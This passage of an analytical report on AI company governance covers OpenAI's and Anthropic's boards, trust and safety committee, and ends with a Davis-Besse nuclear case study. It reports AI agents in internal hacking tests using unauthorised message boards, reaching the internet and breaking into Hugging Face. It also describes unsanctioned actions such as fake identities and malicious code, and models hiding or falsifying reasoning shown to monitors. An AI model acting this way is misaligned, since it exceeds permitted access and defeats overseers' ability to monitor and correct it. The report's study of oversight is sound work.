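Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He described a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. When Musk's lawyer said Sutskever had accused him of a pattern of lying, Altman disputed the description. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

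OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The investigators concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. They found that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The old directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people whose support they would need.

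The summary and the testimony can be reconciled. The directors said they could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety reviews, but they did not claim that a particular product was about to cause a disaster.

Kolter, the head of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified for the company. He said it had not been his experience that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience is weak evidence about 2023.

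On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal. The decision cleared Altman and OpenAI of legal liability but did not settle whether Altman had been candid with the board.

### Why the dismissal failed

The directors were cautious about AI harm but took an enormous risk with OpenAI itself, which could have defeated their purpose. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, largely the same people would have kept building similar models at a company with no nonprofit board above it.

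The directors seem to have had little idea how employees would react to Altman's dismissal. They had heard complaints from a few senior executives, whose views were not a reliable guide to those of the other 700 people. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the dismissal put at risk. The directors had no safety staff of their own who could have told them more or vouched for them.

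The directors' explanation was too vague to persuade anyone. Employees who read that Altman had been less than candid couldn't judge whether he had hidden something serious. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard at the time that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The directors may have had good reasons for their silence, such as the risk of a libel suit or the need to protect executives who had complained in confidence. But staff had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, or with four directors who would not say what he had done.

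One conclusion is that safety needs steadier overseers. A director who had removed chief executives before would probably have commissioned an outside investigation, kept a written record of each misleading statement, secured the successor's support and prepared Microsoft for the news. Employees might also have been slower to dismiss the judgment of a well-known banker or former official. These preparations would have been risky, because anyone the directors consulted could have warned Altman and given him time to organise resistance. However, the directors met that resistance even though they kept their plan secret.

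The opposite conclusion is that steadier overseers will not use their power. A company that appoints directors to prevent another crisis is likely to choose people who avoid confrontation. Managers can see this, so they have little reason to fear dismissal. The crisis may have made even brave directors' threats less credible, because everyone at OpenAI now knows that the board fired the chief executive and then had to take him back.

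The experience of 2023 may make directors both better at removing a chief executive and less inclined to try. The biggest change since then is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model without dismissing anyone, so a worried director no longer has to choose between a private complaint and a public crisis. The committee's two requests for delays suggest that it is not wholly passive, but they don't show how it would behave if Altman strongly resisted.

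### Who came next at OpenAI

Taylor and Summers both knew how to handle a public fight. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board when Musk tried to back out of buying the company, and Summers had held senior posts in two presidential administrations. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart.

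Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she worried about the first replacements because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people who had left. Her concern was reasonable, since Toner studied the risks of AI professionally, while Taylor and Summers were known for their work in software and economics.

The next appointments brought in some of that expertise. Paul Nakasone, who joined in June 2024, had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and Inside Philanthropy considers him a good match for the OpenAI Foundation's interest in making society more resilient to AI. Kolter joined that August. In January 2025 OpenAI added Adebayo Ogunlesi, who ran an infrastructure investment firm and was a senior executive at the asset manager BlackRock. The company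 cited his expertise in corporate finance, infrastructure investment and global market strategy (The Star, *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, 2025). Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the board in July 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement praised them for running global institutions, for "disciplined governance" and for their philanthropy. Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and was at one point its chief risk officer. Someone looking for a cautious overseer might consider that his best qualification, but the announcement mentions it only in his biography. The announcement does not discuss catastrophic risks from AI, and the phrase "responsible deployment" appears only in Vince's comment.

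### An alignment researcher joins

In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who researches alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He led that work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He had also been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

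The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but commentators paid more attention to the timing. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny after its AI agents had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems. The appointment may have been meant to reassure critics, but it also gave one of the people best able to assess such incidents a seat on the committee that oversees them.

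In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained his decision by warning that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. If that feedback is strong enough, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade.

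Christiano is also concerned about how developers train AI agents. They reward an agent for completing tasks, and the agent may learn to seek the reward in ways its developers never wanted, including by evading control and hiding what it has done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical. If developers build superintelligence without much more reliable alignment methods, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

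Christiano put the risk of a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply that the annual risk grows. If the first year passes safely, the chance over the following two is 1 − (0.85 ÷ 0.96), or about 11%, which is nearly 6% a year. He stressed that the numbers are his beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence with outsiders and helping to set common standards. He does not think any developer, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

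Christiano is at least as worried about AI as Toner was, but he has more technical authority, an experienced colleague in Kolter and a committee that can stop a release. However, he and Kolter attend the company's board meetings only as non-voting observers. Although the two bankers can vote there on whether to keep Altman, the directors who know most about AI safety cannot.

This arrangement is reasonable in one respect, since someone who sits only on the Foundation's board has no duty to the company's stockholders and may find it easier to put safety first. But in an urgent dispute about the chief executive, Christiano and Kolter could act only through the Foundation's board, where they would first have to persuade the colleagues who do vote at the company.

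### Anthropic changed without a crisis

Anthropic's overseers have changed in a similar way. The trust's first members came mainly from AI safety, global health and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Two of them, Kanika Bahl of the anti-poverty charity Evidence Action and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, finished their terms in January 2026. The table shows the situation in October 2026, shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

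| Person | Background | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Global health | Chair of the trust |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | Trustee |
| Ben Bernanke | Former Federal Reserve chair | Trustee since July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Trustee since October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Left the trust in 2026 for a job at Anthropic |
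| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Director elected by the trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Director elected by the trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Director elected by the trust |
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the software company Confluent | Director elected by the trust; left in May 2026 |

With Chris Stubbs, its newest appointee, Anthropic's trust had four known members for its five seats (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

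The trust's majority on the board was brief. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Narasimhan's arrival gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, as Ewan Kingston, a professor who teaches business ethics, pointed out in a comment on the trust's influence. When loops listed the directors on 7 October, Kreps's seat was still empty. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore lacked a majority for at least four months, despite its legal right to choose one, because it had not filled the seat.

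Anthropic's experience makes it harder to attribute the new style of overseer to OpenAI's crisis. Both companies were also getting much bigger, selling more to governments and banks, and preparing to go public. Those changes would have made former officials and finance executives attractive as overseers even if OpenAI's directors had not fired Altman. The crisis may have strengthened the preference for such people, but two companies are too few to tell by how much.

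### What each background helps an overseer notice

Nakasone's experience defending military networks is probably the most directly useful for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with that background would want to know who was watching the models, what the logs recorded and why OpenAI was so slow to notice.

A former chief risk officer such as Vince knows how managers understate risks. He would expect written limits, prompt reports when someone exceeds them, and a risk chief who can bypass the chief executive. But those practices come from managing financial risks, and the evidence from bank boards gives little reason to assume they carry over to AI.

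Bernanke studied how bank failures spread through an economy, which could help him spot the danger of thousands of businesses relying on the same AI model. Anthropic said he would contribute to its research on AI's economic effects. His record also shows how hard it is to see a crisis coming. In March 2007 he told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed "likely to be contained".

Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, where companies test products in stages before selling them and look for side effects afterwards. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He may therefore be more patient with long trials than a software executive would be. But a regulator can also refuse to approve a drug company's products, and an AI developer's directors may have to provide that check themselves.

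Fontaine would probably notice if a hostile government could steal or misuse a model. Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. But caution about national security can also favour speed. In the same announcement, Amodei said it was essential that democratic nations keep their lead in AI, and a trustee who agreed might see a long delay as dangerous.

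An alignment researcher is more likely to notice that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, or that an evaluation doesn't support the conclusion managers have drawn from it. Anthropic's trust has had no alignment researcher since Christiano left in 2024. Kingston thinks the trust covers foreign policy and economic disruption well, and loss of control less well.

Kingston also notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Bernanke evidently takes the danger seriously, which might make him more willing to object to a risky release. But he would still have to rely on experts, most of whom work for the company, to work out which releases are risky.

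### Stock listings and conflicts of interest

Commentators often connect the finance appointments with plans to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* called Vélez and Vince the "Wall Street ballast" a company gathers before a listing, though OpenAI said it had not set a date. Quartz (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed a confidential prospectus about a month before Bernanke's appointment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) emphasised Liddell's role in taking General Motors public, while Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record in technology, public service and governance.

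The timing makes the commentators' inference plausible. Investors like familiar names, and stock exchanges' rules on independent directors give a company a reason to recruit outsiders. But a listing does not obviously explain the choice of an astrophysicist or of Christiano, who had just published an estimate of the chance that the AI industry would cause a catastrophe. A director recruited to reassure investors may still be a demanding overseer, but the risk is that they will pay most attention to the dangers investors ask about.

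Critics also allege more specific conflicts. Musk's lawyers highlighted OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has a stake in, including Helion, the payments company Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras. Altman had chaired Helion's board until shortly before the trial. Disclosure and abstention reduce the problem, but other directors may still hesitate to reject a deal that would benefit the chief executive. The Next Web observed that banks like Nubank and BNY are the kind of customers OpenAI wants. If either bank came to depend on OpenAI's models, that bank's chief executive would have a business reason to care whether a release was late.

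Christiano has kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He has agreed to take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI. This deals with the conflict of interest, but it deprives the government's evaluators of his help.

The trust's independence from Anthropic looks less secure after Cuéllar's departure. Anthropic (2026) announced him as a trustee in January 2026, and he resigned later that year to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, and stepping down was the proper course. But even a trustee who owns no shares has a reason to stay on good terms with the company's managers if he hopes to work there later.

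## What have AI overseers delayed, and what have they missed?

Overseers can reduce harm only by using their powers or by making managers expect them to. There is little public evidence that they have done so. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed some releases, and Anthropic's trustees reportedly argued for limiting one. But there is no public evidence that any overseer intervened before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for that attack, so a pre-release review would have missed it.

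### Two delays and a limited rollout

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also asked many other times for more information before its final review, which delayed the release while staff gathered it. He added that nobody had pushed back.

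The two formal requests therefore understate the committee's influence, but they are weak evidence about safety. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what engineers fixed during the delays. Kolter testified almost three months before OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, so that delay did not come from either request.

Without knowing what engineers fixed, outsiders cannot tell whether the delays made the public safer or merely slowed the company. Knowing how many releases the committee reviewed would also help, since two formal delays in ten reviews would suggest a much stricter committee than two in sixty.

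The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Managers may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. A delay that let a rival launch first would be a better test of that authority, but no such case is public.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's trustees encouraged a limited rollout of the company's Mythos model. It is hard to know whether their persuasion mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI now release models to selected partners first, so Anthropic's managers might have done this with Mythos without prompting.

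A limited rollout keeps a model away from most malicious customers, but it doesn't affect what the model does while its developer or an outside body tests it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

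### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. The models also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Not For Private Gain published a detailed criticism the following month. The dates in the two documents largely match.

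| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders had linked suspicious activity to a hacking test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents had crashed an internal service | Closed a known security gap, removed exposed credentials and resumed the tests |
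| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in, but OpenAI did not know its models were responsible | The tests continued |
| 19–21 July | A security alert had led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

An agent sent the first unauthorised message to another agent on 12 May, the day Kolter testified. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the faults they could see. The agents found a new way to communicate by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

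The interruption in early July therefore fixed the wrong problem. Testing stopped for about three days while security staff made useful repairs. But the people in charge did not ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages, because they had not heard about the messages.

OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It says an alert from its own security monitoring started the investigation. Once staff understood what had happened, the company disclosed the incident publicly within a day.

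Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It cites the advice of 27 June and an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also emphasises that OpenAI had not switched on one of its main safeguards for these tests. This safeguard uses AI monitors to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of misconduct.

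OpenAI concedes much of this. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It attributes the failure partly to weak procedures for passing warnings up the company. Not For Private Gain goes further, questioning whether OpenAI obeyed the rule that its directors consider only the mission on safety matters.

The published facts fit OpenAI's explanation better. There is no public evidence that anyone kept the tests running to save money or meet a launch date, and a rule about motives cannot help people who haven't recognised a danger. But OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what they knew about the earlier warnings, so the critics' question is still fair.

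OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. They ought to catch a repeat of the incident, though it is less clear how well they would detect misconduct that nobody has seen before.

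The committee's only publicly known role in the affair came afterwards. By 24 July, other AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI replied that outside advisers were helping with a thorough review under the committee's oversight (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). OpenAI published the promised technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

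### Why the committee's powers did not reach the tests

The committee can halt a release, but the model behind most of the attack was a research model for internal use only. A review that begins when a model approaches launch would not have covered it.

The committee's formal role is wider than that. The restructuring agreements put it in charge of reviewing OpenAI's safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", so it could presumably have asked about the tests. But a launch gives overseers an obvious moment to act, with a date, a file of results and a decision to make, while the restart of 7 July probably looked like routine engineering.

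The committee also depends on the company for its information. When the committee became independent in 2024, OpenAI said it would give the committee regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behaved after release, as well as regular contact with safety and security staff (OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*). From reports like these, the committee can learn only what staff already consider important. In late May, the people who had seen the message board did not grasp its significance.

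OpenAI's leaders seem not to have known the facts, whereas the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's theory knows them and hides them from a tough board. Neither a friendlier committee nor a more intimidating one would therefore have learned more from the leaders. The committee would have needed its own access to incident records, or a rule that staff report every unauthorised internet connection directly to it.

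Its members are also part-time. Two weeks passed between the advice of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face. A committee that met once a month would have had a roughly even chance of meeting in that time, and about a 13% chance of meeting in the four days between the restart and the break-in. Overseers who are not there every day need someone to keep watch on their behalf and the authority to set rules in advance.

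Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any staff of its own. As of September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had no chief executive, and it had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly for grantmaking. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract for this support is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

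Taylor's description is reasonable if it means that engineers, not directors, must build the safeguards, but it is less reassuring about who checks them. A small staff with access to incident logs might have connected the events of May and June, or might have missed them, as OpenAI's own specialists did. But the specialists were trying to restore a service, whereas the committee staff's only job would have been to check whether the models were still contained.

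It is disputed whether one of the teams that would brief the committee still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the company did divide the work among other teams, the assessments may have continued unchanged, but the committee would no longer have a single group responsible for bringing it bad news.

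OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. After the most severe kind of alert, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. If a monitor had issued such an alert under the new rule, they would have had to show that it was safe to continue. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, but a pause of a few hours is far less disruptive than a delayed launch.

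OpenAI does not mention the committee in its description of the new procedures. The procedures may still make the company safer, since the people closest to a test can act much faster than directors. But if those people misjudge an alert, as they misjudged the signs in June, the committee may again find out too late.

Other companies have had similar failures under different forms of oversight. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to outsiders' systems during tests, after someone accidentally left the models connected to the internet. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together. It was also the only one that staff noticed early. Three companies are too few to show which form of oversight works best, but neither a committee that can halt releases nor a trust that can replace directors prevented this kind of accident.

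### Did the release of Astra show oversight working?

OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of the attack and partly because of Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in it. The two reasons are hard to separate. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" ability in hacking. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

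OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and it voluntarily told the White House (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. The new security controls increased the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were.

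OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra within days, about a month after the first announcement.

OpenAI's test results suggest that engineers used that month well, although some of the improvements came from longer-running work. In one set of tests, investigators gave models the hardest tasks from the July evaluation, along with tempting chances to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, took those chances 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These tests measured the same fault that caused the incident.

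Even a perfect test score is weaker evidence than it sounds. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three per cent of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised channels in the July incident would be 36. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test based on a famous incident.

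Astra also became better at refusing dangerous requests. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would still succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters that would block some of them. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, which is sensible if refusals alone cannot stop a persistent attacker.

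Not For Private Gain mainly objects that OpenAI worked out the safeguards for a Critical model while Astra was already waiting. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had last updated in April 2025, did not specify those safeguards, and the company was supposed to do so before any model reached the Critical level.

The complaint is serious. If OpenAI had set the standard in advance, the committee could have checked Astra against it. Instead, OpenAI itself devised the safeguards, tested them and judged them good enough, all within about a month and with a finished product at stake. An overseer in that position should ask which test results would have led managers to keep waiting. If the managers cannot name any, the review does little to hold back a release.

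Not For Private Gain also cites a report in The Information that Astra uses a technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, OpenAI accepted a weaker form of the monitoring it wished it had switched on in July. The company says it has added monitoring for Astra and can automatically stop actions that appear unauthorised.

It is unclear what the committee did about this. OpenAI's announcement of the safeguards does not mention the committee. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article relaying TechCrunch, that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its approach to safety. The committee evidently did not stop the release. It may have examined the evidence and found it convincing,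 or it may have accepted what managers proposed.

Christiano announced on 9 September, after the launch, that he was joining the committee, so his arrival is not evidence of how it judged Astra. He wrote that its other members were taking the risks seriously. His appointment also seems to meet Not For Private Gain's demand that OpenAI have a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board.

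On balance, the Astra delay seems to have reduced risk rather than merely postponed a product, since OpenAI reports better results on the fault that had just caused harm. The episode is much weaker evidence for the value of overseers, because the company's managers announced the slowdown under rules they had written themselves, after a public embarrassment that would have alarmed any board. It would be stronger evidence if minutes showed that the committee had demanded or lengthened the pause.

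### Models that never launch

By November 2026 some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, or even impossible, to control in internal tests. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If so, the safeguard that OpenAI extended after July may become less reliable as models improve.

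Some insiders believe that researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. These sources are anonymous, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources for one story, and neither company disputed in its reply that such models exist.

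OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed internal use more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Researchers studying release dates could easily overlook that delay.

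The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied all of them to the internal tests. There was a legitimate reason to relax some, because testers need to learn what a model can do without safeguards. But this meant that the model OpenAI's researchers were testing was under looser control than the models its customers were using.

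This creates a problem for overseers whose strongest power is to halt a release. If they use it often, managers may keep more of their best models inside the company and use them for research, including on the next generation of models. The company would then look cautious if judged by its number of releases, while the risk of an internal accident might be growing. In the worst case, strict review of releases and loose review of internal use would make a company both slower and less safe.

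Whether overseers review internal use of a model depends on the company. As worded, the mandate of OpenAI's committee appears to give it the authority to examine internal use, which the Preparedness Framework also covers. But using a model internally may not trigger a review the way a launch does.

Anthropic's trustees can ask about internal models but cannot forbid their use. The company must warn the trustees before it transfers a capable model to someone else, but using a model in-house is not a transfer, so this requirement would not apply.

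The law does little to fill the gap. In California, a developer can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to serve as that framework, and Not For Private Gain argues that it is narrower than the Preparedness Framework and applies largely to models that outsiders can use. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may be sincere in promising more than the law requires, but the state may be unable to punish it for breaking those promises.

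OpenAI has begun to move its own checks earlier. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that rewards models for completing tasks. The aim is eventually to write safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers already use them in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

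A safety case would let the committee approve or reject training before it continues, much as a launch file does before a release. It would have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, provided that whoever wrote it knew about the message board. The committee would also have far more to read, because a developer runs many experiments for every model it releases. Part-time directors without staff could examine only a few safety cases closely, and would have to rely on managers to tell them which ones.

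## Do cautious organisations silence safety researchers and internal critics?

Even a cautious overseer may miss a danger if the people who notice it keep quiet. They often work for managers the news would embarrass.

Cautious organisations sometimes silence safety researchers and internal critics because they fear leaks, lawsuits or costly interruptions. Organisations in a hurry do it too, and some of the best-known cases involve both caution and haste. Nuclear power has the longest record of such cases. Managers at one plant punished workers who gave warnings, while managers at another let workers speak but did little about what they reported. The AI cases are more recent, and the companies dispute most of them.

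We know about these cases because something broke, somebody complained or a journalist obtained documents, so we cannot use them to estimate how often cautious organisations silence their staff. If a company frightens everyone into silence, there may be no case to study, and companies that listen to a warning and fix the fault seldom make the news.

### Davis-Besse: warnings without action

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which is more than six inches thick. Cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes that pass through the lid, and boric acid in the water had eaten away the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot, and it had begun to bulge.

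If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the warning signs.

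| Warning sign | What the plant did | What the NRC's inspectors made of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose to at least twice its old level | Repaired one faulty valve in 1999, after which leakage stayed high | It was below the legal limit, so they did not pursue it |
| Boric acid collected on the air coolers | Cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 | They regarded the cleaning as routine maintenance |
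| Acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also held rust | Tried to find the source | They called the problem a distraction for plant staff |
| Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the vessel head | Planned to clean the head and recorded the job as done, but did not finish it | One inspector, who may have seen the photographs, said he would not have thought them significant |

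So people at the plant had recorded the evidence. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, quotes the NRC's conclusion that employees at Davis-Besse raised problems but managers left the problems uncorrected for long periods. Lochbaum, who worked for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, blames managers for obstructing cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly. The GAO did not examine the conduct of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, because other agencies were investigating it.

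The NRC discounted the signs for different reasons. Its resident inspectors did not know that rust and acid could mean a corroding vessel head, so they did not pass on everything they saw. The agency also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", which meant fewer inspections, and it had left several inspection posts vacant. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the incident was preventable. Tests had shown that leaking acid could corrode about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the agency knew the results. At that rate, acid could corrode through the head in about 20 months, slightly less than the time between the plant's refuelling in April 2000 and its shutdown in February 2002.

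Production pressure was clearest in the argument over that shutdown. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect the tubes by the end of the year, which required turning the reactors off. By the end of November, the operators of all the other reactors from the same manufacturer had found cracks. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by December but settled for 16 February.

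The GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even the NRC's own estimate was higher than it normally accepts. The campaign group NIRS accused the agency's managers of putting FirstEnergy's finances first. The accusation may be true, but the NRC documented its decision so poorly that the GAO could not judge whether it was reasonable.

The delay was a bad bargain for FirstEnergy. Managers who expected the steel to hold considered only the certain cost of stopping. The plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $640 million in repairs, other work and replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refuelling shutdown. The company also paid more than $5 million to the NRC and $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

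Caution, as well as haste, can lead managers to keep a reactor running. It earns money while it runs, so a manager who wants more output and one who dislikes losses and upheaval will both want to avoid shutting it down. At an AI company, those two managers might disagree about launching a new model but agree to keep selling an old one after a researcher reports a fault in it.

### What junior staff said when managers left the room

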